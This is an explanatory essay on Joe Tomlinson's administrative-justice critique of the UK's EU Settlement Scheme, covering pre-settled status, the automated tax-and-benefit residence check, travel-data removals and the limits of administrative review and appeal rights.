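# Joe Tomlinson's administrative justice analysis of the EU Settlement Scheme

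## The scheme and Tomlinson's approach to it

The EU Settlement Scheme lets EU citizens who lived in the UK before the end of 2020, and their family members, apply for permission to stay after Brexit. Citizens of Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway and Switzerland use it too. The Home Office, the ministry responsible for immigration, opened the scheme fully on 30 March 2019. Until then, applicants to the Home Office usually submitted a paper form with evidence attached, and a caseworker read it and made the decision. For the new scheme, the Home Office built a phone app, an online form and an automated check of applicants' tax and benefit records.

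Joe Tomlinson's *Quick and Uneasy justice* (2019) analyses the EU Settlement Scheme in terms of administrative justice, meaning the fairness of the whole process by which government makes decisions about individuals, including the rules, the initial decision, the means of challenging it and the support available. Tomlinson, a public lawyer at the University of York, was then research director of the Public Law Project, a legal charity. The charity convened a working group of nineteen academics and practitioners to advise on the report, including barristers, migration researchers and a former immigration judge, though the conclusions are Tomlinson's alone. Stephen Sedley, a former Court of Appeal judge who had helped found the charity about thirty years earlier, wrote the foreword. Sedley recalled the old saying that justice delayed is justice denied and added that "the same can be true of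 justice done in haste".

Tomlinson launched the report in Parliament on 16 July 2019, at a meeting of the all-party group on the rule of law chaired by the MP Dominic Grieve. The House of Lords debated the scheme later that day, and according to the Public Law Project (2019) several peers cited the report in their questions to the minister. According to Paterson's *APPG on the Rule of Law*, Tomlinson called the scheme the first mainstream use of automation in the public sector. The report itself is more cautious and describes public-sector automation as an old practice that was speeding up.

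Tomlinson's 2019 report contains no new empirical evidence, as he states at the start. The scheme had been fully open for less than four months, so he worked from its rules, the Home Office's published results from three test phases, and earlier research on immigration decisions. He offered a framework and some hypotheses for others to test. The University of York's project page, *EU Settlement Scheme*, describes gathering performance data as a second stage. The report therefore predicts how the scheme would work based on its design, and much of it can now be checked against seven years of operation.

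Tomlinson calls his method "end-to-end". He follows an application through four parts of the process: the rules, the application and first decision, redress (ways to challenge a decision and have it put right), and the advice and support available throughout. Other writers had concentrated on the change in EU citizens' legal rights. The four parts depend on one another. For example, a quick and occasionally wrong decision does little harm if the person can get advice and have it corrected cheaply, but a great deal of harm if they can't. Tomlinson also had a reason to look beyond this one scheme, because the government had said that the scheme "sets the tone for the design and values" of the whole immigration system from 2021.

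Tomlinson argues that the scheme sacrificed safeguards for speed. Applicants who succeed at once do so faster than before, but those who don't have weaker redress and support. The better-off among them can reduce the harm by paying for good advice. Tomlinson expected the gap between people's experiences of the same process to widen as the model spread.

### Why the UK needed a scheme, and what it grants

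Before Brexit, EU citizens in Britain did not need immigration permission. Lane (2022) explains how this changed in *The King on the application of the Independent Monitoring Authority*, a High Court judgment. Under the Immigration Act 1971, anyone without a right of abode needs "leave" (permission) to enter or remain. A 1988 Act exempted people with EU free movement rights. Parliament repealed that exemption with effect from 31 December 2020, which brought EU citizens under the 1971 Act.

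The Withdrawal Agreement, the UK-EU treaty on the terms of exit, protects the residence rights of people who had moved before the end of 2020. It also allowed the UK to require them to apply for a new residence status, which the government did. This created an unusual administrative problem because free movement had never obliged anyone to formalise their residence under domestic immigration rules. Millions of people now had to show their identity and how long they had lived in the country. Tomlinson cites an estimate of 3,438,000 EU citizens in the UK in 2017, excluding Irish citizens, plus 131,000 partners from outside the EU.

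The scheme grants two statuses. Settled status is permission to stay without a time limit. In 2019 it normally required five years' continuous residence, with no more than six months abroad in any twelve-month period, although childbirth, serious illness, study, training or an overseas posting could excuse a longer absence. People who had not yet lived in the country long enough could get pre-settled status, which is permission to stay for five years. They had to show at least one month's residence in the six months before they applied. Once they reached five years, they could apply again for settled status. The expiry date on pre-settled status and the need for a second application turned out to be the weakest part of the design.

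The Home Office had a good case on the criteria themselves. Earlier EU residence law generally protected people who were working, studying or supporting themselves, and some of them also needed comprehensive sickness insurance. The scheme required only residence, so someone caring for relatives at home, with no job or insurance, could qualify despite failing the old test. Settled status also lapses only after five years' absence from the UK, compared with two for the old right of permanent residence. Tomlinson acknowledges all this, and Lane likewise found the scheme more generous than the treaty in giving leave on the basis of residence alone.

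### Making an application

An applicant in 2019 had to satisfy the Home Office on identity, residence and "suitability", which mainly meant having no serious criminal record. The first step was to prove identity through an app called EU Exit: ID Document Check. The applicant downloaded the app, stated whether they were an EU citizen or a non-EU family member, and entered a code sent to their phone or email. They then placed the phone on their passport to read the chip, scanned their face, took a passport-style photograph and confirmed the passport details on the screen.

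Applicants then followed a link to an online form on the government's website, where they stated which status they wanted and whether they had held other nationalities or used other names. They next entered their National Insurance number, which identifies a person in the tax and benefit systems. This started the automated residence check against the records of HM Revenue and Customs and the Department for Work and Pensions. If the check confirmed less than five years of residence, applicants for settled status could upload or post documents to cover the gaps. Applicants then answered questions about criminal convictions and involvement in extremism, and finally declared that the information was correct.

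Applicants received their decision by email. In the last test phase, from January to March 2019, it usually came within one to four days, which was unusually fast for an immigration decision. Successful EU citizens received a digital status with no physical document.

The app ran only on Android phones at first. *Immigration* (2019), Parallel Parliament's record of a written answer by the minister Brandon Lewis, dates the trial version for iPhones to October 2019, nearly seven months after the scheme fully opened. That version worked only on the iPhone 8 and later models. By November, iPhone 7 owners could use it too, according to the University of York's *An iOS version of the EU Exit* (2019). The university had been lending Android devices to staff who wanted to apply.

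Lewis stressed that the app was optional, and there were other routes. Applicants could book an appointment at a document-scanning centre or post their passport to the Home Office. Local authorities ran the centres, and some charged for the service. People whose identity card had no chip had to use the post. These routes took time and sometimes cost money, and posting a passport meant being without it for a while. Applicants without a suitable phone therefore faced an extra step at the start of a scheme that Tomlinson described as "a giant experiment in administrative justice".

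### Objections to the legal design

The scheme unsurprisingly rests on the Immigration Rules, which set out who may enter and stay in the UK. Governments have preferred to regulate immigration this way since the Immigration Act 1971. Tomlinson nevertheless identifies three objections. First, Parliament barely scrutinises the Rules, because the Home Office drafts them and changes stand unless Parliament disapproves them. Second, the Rules lack the authority of an Act of Parliament, which the Immigration Law Practitioners' Association thought wrong for a scheme that carries out a treaty commitment. Third, ministers can keep amending the Rules through a statement of changes, regardless of what people understood the terms to be when they applied.

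An episode from before the scheme fully opened supports this worry. The government had promised to exclude only serious or persistent criminals and threats to national security, but the first version of the rules also required refusal of anyone subject to a removal decision for misusing, or simply not exercising, free movement rights. Scrutiny in Parliament had not narrowed this rule when the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a charity, went to court. The Home Office settled the case by agreeing to apply the rule only where refusal would be proportionate.

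Tomlinson was more concerned about pre-settled status. In the last test phase, 31% of the 187,959 decided applications ended in pre-settled status, so a very large number of people were going to hold a status that expired. Tomlinson warned that many of them could have no legal basis for staying once it did, and that future governments could change the terms or under-resource the scheme before then. Ministers had already begun to treat the two groups differently. Under three sets of regulations made in 2019, settled status was enough by itself to claim certain benefits or get housing help, but people with pre-settled status also needed another EU right to reside.

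The scheme also had an application deadline, which was 30 June 2021 with a withdrawal treaty and 31 December 2020 without one. Tomlinson granted that a deadline was useful because it encourages a steady flow of applications. But he argued that it split the scheme into two processes, one before the date and one after, and that nobody had designed the second. The design "effectively stores for another day" the problem of how the Home Office would treat late applicants.

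### What became of the warnings

In November 2022, the High Court heard a challenge to the expiry of pre-settled status. The Independent Monitoring Authority, a watchdog that the UK had to set up under the Withdrawal Agreement, brought the case. It argued that people could not lawfully lose their residence rights merely because they had failed to apply a second time. According to the Authority, about 2.2 million people held pre-settled status when it brought the case, and the first grants would run out in August 2023. The European Commission and the3million, a group that represents EU citizens in the UK, intervened. The Public Law Project acted for the3million.

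Mr Justice Lane ruled against the Home Office on 21 December 2022. Irish Legal News' *Brexit* quotes him calling the consequences of limited leave running out "extremely serious", since the person becomes an overstayer and may commit a criminal offence by remaining. According to the Home Office (2025), he found that the residence rights that go with pre-settled status cannot expire while the holder still meets the treaty's conditions, and that a holder who meets its conditions for permanent residence acquires that right automatically, without applying for settled status.

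Robert Jenrick, then a Home Office minister, told the Commons in January 2023 that the government disagreed with the judgment and intended to appeal (Parallel Parliament, 2023). By mid-February it had dropped the appeal, which the3million (2023) welcomed as an "uncommon decision". Tomlinson had described expiry as a risk to a large number of people, but the court went further and found that the design breached the treaty.

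Since September 2023 the Home Office has extended pre-settled status shortly before it runs out, at first by two years and later by five. It has also removed the expiry date from what employers and landlords see online. This deals with the immediate danger, but the extended status still has an expiry date. The second finding, on automatic permanent residence, helps only people who spent the five years as workers, students or in another category that the treaty recognises, and their families. People who qualified under the scheme's more generous residence test may have no such right and still need settled status.

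In January 2025 the Home Office began converting pre-settled status to settled status automatically, without an application, where official records show enough residence. The Home Office's *EU Settlement Scheme (EUSS) status automation update* (2026) records 87,000 such grants by the end of 2025. By then the scheme had given status to over 5.8 million people, of whom an estimated 1.4 million held pre-settled status. The Home Office's *How many Indefinite Leave (Settlement and EUSS settled status) grants* (2026) puts the number of people with pre-settled status at 1.2 million on 30 June 2026, though some of them may have left the country.

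Pre-settled status can still end in other ways. In April 2026 the Home Office began removing it from people who have clearly stopped living in the UK, starting with those absent for the last five years. They receive notice, a chance to explain and a right of appeal.

A separate policy is harder to reconcile with the 2022 ruling. When officials conclude that they granted pre-settled status in error, they let it expire rather than extend or convert it. The Electronic Immigration Network's *EU citizens’ rights group begins legal challenge over Home Office* describes a woman who was Portuguese by birth but had no Portuguese passport when she applied. The Home Office later decided that she had not proved her citizenship in time. According to Withers (2026), in *Before seeking to return, shouldn't we honour our Brexit promises*, almost 1,500 people have been told of such errors.

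The Home Office replies that these people may stay until the expiry date and can apply for settled status, with a right of appeal if it refuses. The Independent Monitoring Authority's *IMA continues to raise concerns over EUSS status granted in error*, from November 2026, calls the policy incompatible with the treaty, and the3million has begun legal action. On its face, the Authority's argument is stronger, because expiry again ends people's status without a decision and the safeguards that would come with one.

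The scheme, which Tomlinson called "pop-up", has also received far more late applications than it was built to handle. The Independent Monitoring Authority's *The Evolution and Challenges of the EU Settlement Scheme (EUSS)* counts 744,289 between the June 2021 deadline and September 2025. The Home Office accepts a late application if the person had reasonable grounds for the delay. Since August 2023, it has examined those grounds before treating the application as valid, and only a valid application protects a person's rights while they wait. Somebody who learns that they lack status when a new employer asks for proof may therefore have no protection until the Home Office accepts their grounds. The Authority considers the change permissible under the treaty, but expects the remaining cases to get harder because old evidence of residence is difficult to find. It has also identified about 1,000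 more children in state care who may be eligible.

The 2023 change is the sort of amendment that critics of the Immigration Rules had feared. But in July 2025 the government relaxed the residence test, so that a holder of pre-settled status now needs only 30 months in the UK out of the last 60. The treaty, which the UK had not ratified when Tomlinson wrote, now guarantees minimum rights that the courts enforce. For years those rights did not clearly extend to people who held status under the scheme's more generous criteria but fell outside the treaty's terms. Ministers had assured them of equal treatment, and in November 2025 Parliament put that into an Act.

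## How the automated residence check works and where it can fail

The automated residence check starts when an applicant enters a National Insurance number in the online form. The Home Office's system sends the number and the applicant's name and date of birth to HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC) and the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP). Software called the Citizen Matching Layer then identifies the person and searches each department's databases. HMRC returns details such as employers' names, start and leaving dates, taxable pay and self-assessment income. DWP returns the type of benefit, the dates of the claim, any date of death and a flag for people who have gone abroad.

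The Home Office applies rules it calls "business logic" to these records to calculate how long the person has been continuously resident. Five years or more is a pass and anything less is a partial pass. A fail means the applicant's details matched no records. According to Tomlinson, an official becomes involved only at this point. The process he describes matches records and applies rules, without a model trained on past decisions, so its errors come from missing records, failed matches or the way the rules count residence.

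Tomlinson wrote that the Home Office had not disclosed the algorithm. The full logic was undisclosed, but Home Office guidance first published on 29 March 2019 outlines it. The check works backwards from the date of application through seven tax years, looking for evidence of residence in each month. According to the Home Office's *How the automated check calculates the period of residence*, a single payslip, weekly or monthly, counts as a month of residence, and a tax return showing self-employed income counts for the whole tax year. More than six months without evidence in any twelve-month period breaks continuity, so an applicant with records for every other month over five years passes.

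The caseworker sees a grid of months, each with a tick or a dash, but not the applicant's employer, income or benefits. The Home Office does not keep the underlying data either. This protects privacy, but it means the caseworker has nothing to compare the ticks against.

### What the trials showed

The Home Office ran three trials before the scheme fully opened. The first, from August to October 2018, covered staff at twelve NHS trusts in north-west England and staff and students at three Liverpool universities, with officials on site to help. The Home Office made 924 decisions in this trial and classed 787 (85%) as "straightforward". The second trial extended to health, social care and university staff across the UK and to some children in care, and 84% of its 27,211 decisions were "straightforward". The third was open to anyone with an EU passport or a biometric residence card. The Home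 Office decided 187,959 of those applications and refused none.

The "straightforward" cases included people who already had a permanent residence document or indefinite leave to remain (the usual form of permanent permission), who did not need the tax and benefit check to prove their residence. In the first trial, 93 of the 591 people who got settled status had one of these. The label must also have covered many grants of pre-settled status, since there were 196 more straightforward cases than grants of settled status. Most of the people given pre-settled status may well have lived in the UK for less than five years, but the figures don't distinguish them from people whose records were incomplete.

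The lack of refusals is also weak evidence that the check was accurate. The Home Office does not refuse anyone solely because of the check, so a mistake usually leads to a request for documents. If applicants cannot find them, or accept the result, the mistake leaves them with pre-settled status. All eleven administrative reviews decided during the second trial concerned people who had received pre-settled status and wanted settled status, and ten of the reviews succeeded. In *The Brexit Prototype*, Tomlinson (2022) gives the example of Richard Bertinet, a chef who has lived in the UK since 1988 but whom the Home Office initially refused settled status.

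Tomlinson found the trial results reassuring "at least at a surface level". He suspected that the pass rate in the first trial was high because the hospital and university staff who took part tend to have regular payslips. The third trial was much larger, and the government said its results could largely be extrapolated to EU citizens in general.

### How automated the decisions were

In September 2019, Tomlinson and Welsh (2019) cited a newer figure showing that 73% of applicants had not had to submit any documents as evidence of residence. They took this to mean that 73% of decisions were "essentially automated decisions". The figure comes from an Advertising Standards Authority ruling on a Home Office radio advert, which had told listeners that they needed only a passport or identity card and an online form. The regulator found this misleading because the Home Office had asked for residence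 documents in the other 27% of cases.

Tomlinson and Welsh's reading goes too far. The 73% covers only adult cases and again includes people who already held permanent residence or indefinite leave. It also counts every decision, whether or not the applicant got settled status. Some of these applicants had to send other documents, such as proof of a family relationship. The Home Office's guidance mentions "the introduction of automated decision making" only in a January 2025 update.

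They had a point about the narrower question of residence, though. A caseworker who sees only ticks and dashes has little basis for disagreeing with the result of the check. The figure supports the conclusion that official records alone settled the question of residence in 73% of adult decisions, and some of those records were old immigration grants.

### Benefits and grievances

Tomlinson accepts that the check has advantages. It is fast, and research finds that speed is among the things people most want from administrative processes. It should also be cheap. An agreement between HMRC and the Home Office estimated that the data link, which also served a separate income check, would cost £1.1 million to develop and run. That is a tiny part of the £410 million to £460 million that the Home Office expected the whole scheme to cost, but it doesn't show how much the check saved.

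Tomlinson used a typology by the socio-legal scholar Michael Adler to identify six kinds of grievance that the scheme was likely to cause: wrong or unreasonable decisions, administrative errors and bad treatment by staff, delay, poor communication, unavailable or deficient services, and objections to the policy itself. Adler devised the typology for administration without computers and tried to combine lawyers' categories, such as errors of fact, with the terms ordinary people use when they complain.

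The most serious risk is a wrong decision, and that risk depends heavily on which data the check uses. Tomlinson reports a concern that DWP's records are poorer than HMRC's, which would hurt vulnerable people because they are more likely to depend on benefits. The Immigration Law Practitioners' Association's *Briefing on Issues with the Automated Residency Checks*, written for a Commons debate in June 2019, shows that the counting rules made this worse. Jobseeker's Allowance counted for every month of a claim, but a Universal Credit claim of one to eleven months counted only for the month in which it began, and a claim of 12 to 23 months counted as 12. Someone who spent eleven months on Universal Credit with no other record would therefore be credited with one month, where eleven months of payslips would have counted in full, and the ten-month gap in their record would be enough to break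 continuous residence.

Several disability benefits and Carer's Allowance followed the same rule, and ILPA warned of discrimination against disabled people. It also objected that the check left out child benefit, child tax credit and working tax credit, although HMRC holds those records, and saw no principled reason for the omission. Women are more likely to receive these benefits and so more likely to fall short of the required residence. The Home Office could fix both problems, unlike poor data, by changing what the check counts.

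The match may fail because of a small administrative error, such as an employer registering a worker under a different spelling or an applicant leaving out a maiden name. Because the Home Office doesn't retain the data, there is no audit trail to show what went wrong. Open Rights Group's *EU Settled Status Automated Data Checks*, a joint briefing with ILPA, argued that officials should check manually for system errors whenever someone challenged a refusal of settled status.

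One delay occurred in the second trial, when HMRC's systems went down over a weekend. Applicants received a "not found" message, and anyone who took it at face value would have thought HMRC had no record of them.

The Home Office tells applicants which periods lack evidence but not why, because it says reasons could help identity thieves. ILPA replied that the Home Office had not shown how this would happen. It pointed out that a matching error could give two people with identical records opposite results without either of them knowing. A list of missing months is enough for applicants who have other evidence, such as bank statements, but it doesn't help those whose records are wrong and who have nothing else to submit.

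The automated check is barely available to children, because they generally have no National Insurance number and little contact with HMRC or DWP. Their families must prove residence some other way. A rough estimate put the number of EU citizens under 18 in the UK at 727,000 in 2017.

Finally, some people object to the policy itself, including the sharing of tax and benefit data for immigration purposes, and a more accurate check would not satisfy them.

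### The same record in 2019 and 2026

An invented example shows how much the check's result depends on the counting rule. Marta, an EU citizen, arrives in the UK and works for 19 months, spends 22 months at home caring for a child, then works for another 19 months. She never leaves the country. When she applies after five years, HMRC has payroll records for 38 of the last 60 months.

Under the 2019 rules she gets a partial pass, because her 22-month gap is far longer than the six months allowed in any twelve. The form lists the missing months, and she can upload documents to cover enough of them. If she has none, or assumes that the computer must be right, she gets pre-settled status despite qualifying for settled status. HMRC may well have paid her child benefit throughout the gap, but the check doesn't include those records.

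Now suppose that Marta holds pre-settled status in 2026 and has the same pattern of records for the last 60 months. Since 9 April the automated check has required only 30 months of tax or benefit records in that period. Marta has 38, so she can get settled status without applying or explaining the gap, unless her criminal record prevents it. The Home Office relaxed the residence rule itself in July 2025, but the automated system kept applying the old test for nine months. During that time Marta would have qualified if she had applied, but she would not have received settled status automatically.

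The total number of automatic upgrades rose from 87,000 at the end of 2025 to 115,770 by 30 June 2026, according to the3million's *Automatic upgrades to settled status*. This was slower than in 2025, though the easier test had applied for less than three months. Only adult EEA and Swiss citizens who lived in the UK by the end of 2020 can be upgraded automatically. Family members from outside the EEA, children and people whose status rests on certain derived rights must still apply, as must anyone who has since held another immigration status.

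### Using the data to remove status

The removals of pre-settled status that began in April 2026 use the same records as the upgrades, plus Home Office travel data. According to a Home Office letter to the3million on 4 June (Home Office, 2026), the system checks tax and benefit records about six weeks before a person's status expires, then either grants settled status or extends pre-settled status by five years. Each morning, it compares the previous day's extended cases with travel data and ranks them by length of absence. Caseworkers start with the longest absences and check each person's record against passenger information from carriers. They may also grant settled status to people with the shortest absences. A case that nobody reaches within six weeks leaves the list, and the person keeps the extended status.

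If a caseworker concludes that someone has been away too long, the Home Office sends a "minded to curtail" notice by email, with a text message to alert them. The person has 28 days to prove residence or explain why losing their status would be disproportionate. In a letter of 24 March, the Home Office (2026) said it would usually give another 28 days to anyone who asked. If someone doesn't reply, a caseworker checks their original application for signs of vulnerability and, if there are any, writes again and waits another 28 days.

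The3million's *EUSS automation* reports that in October 2026 the Home Office expected to put everyone with pre-settled status through the process by April 2028, well before many people's status expires.

This makes gaps in the data more serious. When the Home Office is deciding whether to grant settled status, someone with a missing record has to do some paperwork or is left with pre-settled status. When it is considering whether to remove someone's existing status, a missing record can contribute to their losing it, and if they miss the email, they may lose it without having put their case. The Home Office accepts that these people may not be expecting a message and may have out-of-date contact details. In an early 2025 letter to the chair of the Commons Home Affairs Committee, it had presented border data only as another way "to evidence UK residence".

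HMRC's attempt to stop child benefit for people who had moved abroad shows how such checks can fail. The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) describes how HMRC used Home Office travel data to find absences of more than twelve weeks. In a 2024 pilot, HMRC first removed anyone whose payroll records showed that they were still working in the UK. It dropped this step for the full rollout in August 2025 because its temporary staff lacked the experience to carry it out. It opened 23,794 enquiries and suspended payments immediately. People who had flown out of Northern Ireland and come home through Dublin appeared never to have returned. According to the National Audit Office's *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce Child Benefit fraud*, more than 8,000 eligible claimants lost their payments without warning.

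The Home Office replies that HMRC's mistake was to drop the payroll check, and that the scheme always considers tax and benefit records first. The Home Office also gives notice before acting and is starting with people who appear to have been absent for five years. An apparent absence of that length is much stronger evidence than an absence of twelve weeks. In a further letter of 8 June, the Home Office (2026) said that caseworkers look for missing journeys, such as two departures with no return between them, and generally leave a person's status alone if the gaps create real doubt.

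But the tax check gives the least protection to people with few or no records, and the travel data is used mainly on them because anyone with 30 months of records should already have been upgraded. A parent who lives on a partner's income and drives to France through the Channel Tunnel could have no payslips to show that they came back if the return journey is missing from the data. Even with the payroll check, only 61% of the enquiries HMRC opened in its pilot turned out to concern ineligible claimants. The risk to people who still live in the UK will therefore grow if caseworkers move down the list from five-year absences to shorter ones.

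The legality of the process is also disputed, because the Withdrawal Agreement allows the UK to verify someone's right of residence in specific cases of reasonable doubt, but not "systematically". The Home Office argues that it writes only to individuals whose records raise such a doubt. However, it finds them by running the same checks on everyone in the group, so this argument looks weak.

### What the Home Office publishes

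Outsiders have never had enough information to measure the check's errors. The privacy campaign group medConfidential called the business logic a "black box" in its January 2019 report, *Automated data checks in the EU Settlement Scheme*. It asked the Home Office to publish the logic, how it had been tested, and how often applicants' details failed to match HMRC and DWP records. It also asked what would happen to people who received settled status by mistake.

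By September, as Tomlinson and Welsh complained, the regular statistics gave little more than the number of applications, their outcomes, and applicants' nationalities, ages and local areas. "Other outcome" combined withdrawn, invalid and void applications, and the statistics didn't show how long the 188,600 open cases had been waiting or why. The 73% figure had become public only because somebody complained about a radio advert. Tomlinson and Welsh called this "data asymmetry" because the digital system gave officials far more information about the process than it gave anyone else.

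Their criticism still applies to the most important part of the system. The3million's *EU Settlement Scheme Statistics* (2022), which the group updates every quarter, still supplements the official figures with answers to Freedom of Information requests. The Home Office has explained the order of the steps in the removal process but refuses to release its detailed method for using travel data, because people might change their behaviour to avoid immigration controls. That is a reasonable ground for withholding some details, but not for withholding error rates, such as how many people who receive a removal notice turn out to live in the UK.

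Tomlinson developed the wider argument with Jack Maxwell, a barrister, in *Experiments in Automating Immigration Systems* (2022). The book covers the scheme alongside a voice recognition system used to detect cheating in English tests and an algorithm that flagged "risky" visa applications. Their summary, *Experimental automation in the UK immigration system* (Center for Human Rights and Global Justice), describes a recurring pattern in which the Home Office introduces a system with little evidence that it works and little thought for the harm it could do, then fails to put things right when it goes wrong. The courts must then find a remedy using procedures designed for older forms of administration. The government should therefore look for evidence of harm before it deploys a system.

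The residence check fits this pattern less well than the other two. The Home Office tested it on more than 200,000 applications and made sure that a poor result could not by itself lead to refusal. The use of travel data for removals is closer to what Tomlinson and Maxwell describe, because the people affected did not ask for a decision and stand to lose by it. HMRC's case shows that a trial alone is not enough. HMRC piloted its system but then removed the main safeguard without formally assessing the risk, so the system it used on the public was different from the one it had tested.

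## Challenging a decision

When the automated check misses part of an applicant's history, or a caseworker misreads their documents, the harm depends on how easily the applicant can get the result corrected. UK immigration law offers three main ways to do this. Tomlinson describes them in his 2019 report, and the table shows how they worked that year.

| | Administrative review | Tribunal appeal | Judicial review |
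| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who decides | A different Home Office official | An independent judge of the First-tier Tribunal | A judge, usually in the Upper Tribunal |
| What they examine | The papers, for casework errors (under the scheme, new evidence too) | The facts and the law, on paper or at a hearing | Whether the decision was lawful, for example whether the procedure was fair |
| What they can do | Change the decision | Replace the decision | Declare the decision unlawful, so that the Home Office must decide again |
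| Cost to the applicant | £80, with a refund in some cases | £80 on paper, £140 with a hearing | Court and lawyers' fees, and a risk of paying the other side's costs |

An appeal on paper cost the applicant no more than a review, but it cost the state much more. The Immigration Act 2014 had cut the types of decision that people could appeal against from 17 to four. David Bolt, then the Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration, notes in *An inspection of Administrative Reviews* (2020) that the government expected to save £261 million over ten years by replacing appeals with reviews. He found that the Home Office had still not published any analysis of what it had actually saved. Claims under EU law were among the four types that kept a right of appeal, so a scheme without one would give EU citizens weaker redress than they had before Brexit.

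Tomlinson had studied the effects of the 2014 Act with Robert Thomas, another public lawyer. About 49% of appeals succeeded before the Act restricted them. Administrative reviews carried out in the UK succeeded in 8% of cases in 2015/16 and 3.4% the year after.

### What applicants could do in 2019

The simplest remedy was to apply again, which was free and open to anyone refused before the end of 2020. Tomlinson accepts that this was often quicker and better than a formal challenge, particularly for someone who had left out a document. Reapplying did little for people who kept running into the same problem.

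Applicants had 28 days from the decision to request an administrative review, which cost £80. Review was open to those who had received pre-settled status but believed they qualified for settled status, and to those refused because they did not meet the residence or nationality requirements. The reviewer could accept new evidence and ask for more, which reviewers of other immigration decisions could not do. Applicants could also pursue a review and a new application at the same time.

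People refused for criminal or other misconduct could not get an administrative review. If a new application was pointless, their only remedy was judicial review. By the end of November 2019, the Home Office had refused only five people on these grounds, out of more than 2.2 million concluded applications. But these refusals depend on a judgment about a person's conduct and how much it should count against them, which is a strong reason to let an independent judge consider the merits.

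### "No deal, no appeal"

In June 2018 the Home Office originally promised that people who applied from 30 March 2019 would have a statutory right of appeal, subject to Parliament's approval. The Withdrawal Agreement also supported a right of appeal, because it carried over the safeguards of EU free movement law, which require redress that examines both the legality of a decision and the facts behind it.

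The Home Office could set up administrative review through the Immigration Rules, but only an Act of Parliament could create a right of appeal. The government's immigration bill of late 2018 didn't include one. That December, the government said in a policy paper that if the UK left without a withdrawal agreement, EU citizens would have only administrative review and judicial review, a position Tomlinson summed up as "no deal, no appeal". The scheme would go ahead with or without an agreement.

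Without a Brexit deal, the government would have had no treaty obligation to provide an appeal. But making the right of appeal depend on a deal makes little sense as a way of designing redress, because an applicant would face the same form, the same automated check and the same risk of error either way. Tomlinson thought this showed, perhaps more than any other part of the scheme, how far the politics of Brexit was determining the quality of justice people received.

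### Did the redress fit the disputes?

Tomlinson's main argument is that the scheme had left out the remedy best suited to the disputes it was likely to cause, an appeal to a tribunal. The automated check creates disputes about data, such as a missing payroll record, and about rules that the Home Office had not fully disclosed. Other disputes concern ordinary facts, such as when someone arrived, whether a document is valid, or who the applicant is. Judicial review tests whether a decision was lawful and is poorly suited to settling such facts. An administrative reviewer can look at the facts but works for the department that made the decision. A tribunal judge is independent, can hear evidence and can replace the decision.

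Tomlinson says there are good reasons to concentrate on getting first decisions right, since that prevents the need for redress. The courts had not yet heard a challenge to an automated decision of this kind, so nobody knew how well judicial review would work. He also suggests that administrative review might work better under this scheme than elsewhere because applicants could submit new evidence.

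A larger difficulty is that nobody had a developed theory of what makes a remedy "fit" a grievance. Tomlinson takes the term from the researchers Varda Bondy and Andrew Le Sueur, who made good fit one of their principles for designing redress. Such a theory would have to consider, among other things, whether a dispute is about fact, law or discretion, how serious an uncorrected error would be, and whether the decision-maker needs special expertise. Tomlinson blames academic research as well as the government for the lack of one. Without it, his comparison of what each body can do is plausible, but he cannot show that an appeal would be worth the extra cost and delay.

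The argument is strongest when the dispute is about ordinary facts. A health visitor could tell a judge that Marta, the carer in the earlier example, was in the country throughout her 22 months without payroll records. The argument is weaker when the dispute is about the hidden workings of the check. With no stored tax and benefit data to examine, a judge would have to rely mainly on the applicant's own evidence. Marta could win her appeal without anyone finding out why the check had missed her, and the next person with the same problem would have to start again.

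### What the first reviews showed

The first real evidence came from freedom of information requests. Welsh and Tomlinson's *Administrative Review and the EU Settlement Scheme* reported that the Home Office had received 451 requests for review by 12 September 2019 and decided 325 of them. In 291 of those decisions (89.5%), it had replaced pre-settled status with settled status.

Of the 325 administrative reviews decided, 291 succeeded. This could mean that administrative review was working well, that first decisions were often wrong, or that applicants were supplying evidence they had not sent the first time. Welsh and Tomlinson used refunds of the £80 fee to separate these explanations. The Home Office refunded the fee when a review succeeded without new evidence or when a request was invalid, and it had processed 192 refunds by 18 September. Figures from May suggested that 8% of requests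 were invalid, which would be about 36 of the 451 requests. Subtracting those leaves 156 refunds, equal to 48% of the decided reviews. If that is right, more than half of the successful applicants won on evidence the Home Office already had.

The Home Office disagreed, saying that most of the changed decisions involved new information from the applicant rather than caseworker errors (Bulman, 2019, *Nine out of 10 appeals challenging Home Office over EU settlement scheme*).

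Bolt's inspection largely supports the Home Office on this point. His team obtained a breakdown of requests received in April and May 2019. By the time of the count, these had led to 148 changed decisions, 116 (78%) because of fresh evidence and 32 without it. This is better evidence than the refunds because it records the reason for each result, although it covers only two months. Bolt also found that 58 of 419 requests (14%) were invalid, a larger share than Welsh and Tomlinson had assumed. Using that share in their calculation lowers the result from 48% to about 40%.

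Bolt also gives a lower success rate. Between April and August 2019, the Home Office changed its decision in 288 of 353 valid cases, or 82%. This appears to conflict with the earlier figures, because Bolt counts 65 unsuccessful reviews by the end of August and the freedom of information response gives only 34 by mid-September. Welsh and Tomlinson had complained that the Home Office answered each request with a snapshot from a live database, which may explain the difference. On either count, the great majority of reviews succeeded.

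Most successes relied on new evidence, but review staff told Bolt's inspectors that when the scheme fully opened, the automated check found no trace of "a small proportion" of applicants who did have tax or benefit records. The staff noticed because people kept asking why they had received only pre-settled status after years of paying tax. In May 2019 the review unit got access to the system and began rerunning the check, which let it correct some decisions without asking the applicant for anything. Successes of this kind fell to 11 in June and July combined.

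The failures Tomlinson had predicted did happen, but Home Office review, the remedy he considered weaker, was good at correcting some of them. A reviewer could rerun the check, which a tribunal judge could not do. Reviewers also gave people extra time to find documents, even when this meant missing the 28-day target, and contacted elderly and mentally ill applicants more often than their guidance required. The share of reviews finished on time dropped from 94% in April to 73% in August, mainly because reviewers were waiting for evidence.

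The reviewers were not independent. They worked in a separate unit in Manchester, while the main decision-making team was in Liverpool. Bolt judged this to be as much separation as the Home Office could achieve with both under one director general, and added that any internal review "will struggle to prove it is truly 'independent'". Once a caseworker had proved competent, managers checked only a quarter of their decisions to grant a better status, but they still checked every decision to uphold the original result, a safeguard that favoured applicants.

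The success rate is also a poor guide to the quality of the scheme's other decisions. About 885,000 decisions may have been open to challenge, so only around one person in 2,000 asked for a review. Most of the rest had probably received the right status, because many people with pre-settled status had not yet lived in the UK for five years. People who paid £80 for a review were probably those most certain of a mistake. But others with a wrong decision may have applied again for free, lacked documents, or not realised that they had been given the lesser status. The Home Office did not publish the number of repeat applications, so outsiders could not tell how common they were. Colin Yeo, an immigration barrister who had sat on Tomlinson's working group, asked how many applicants were wrongly accepting a bad decision.

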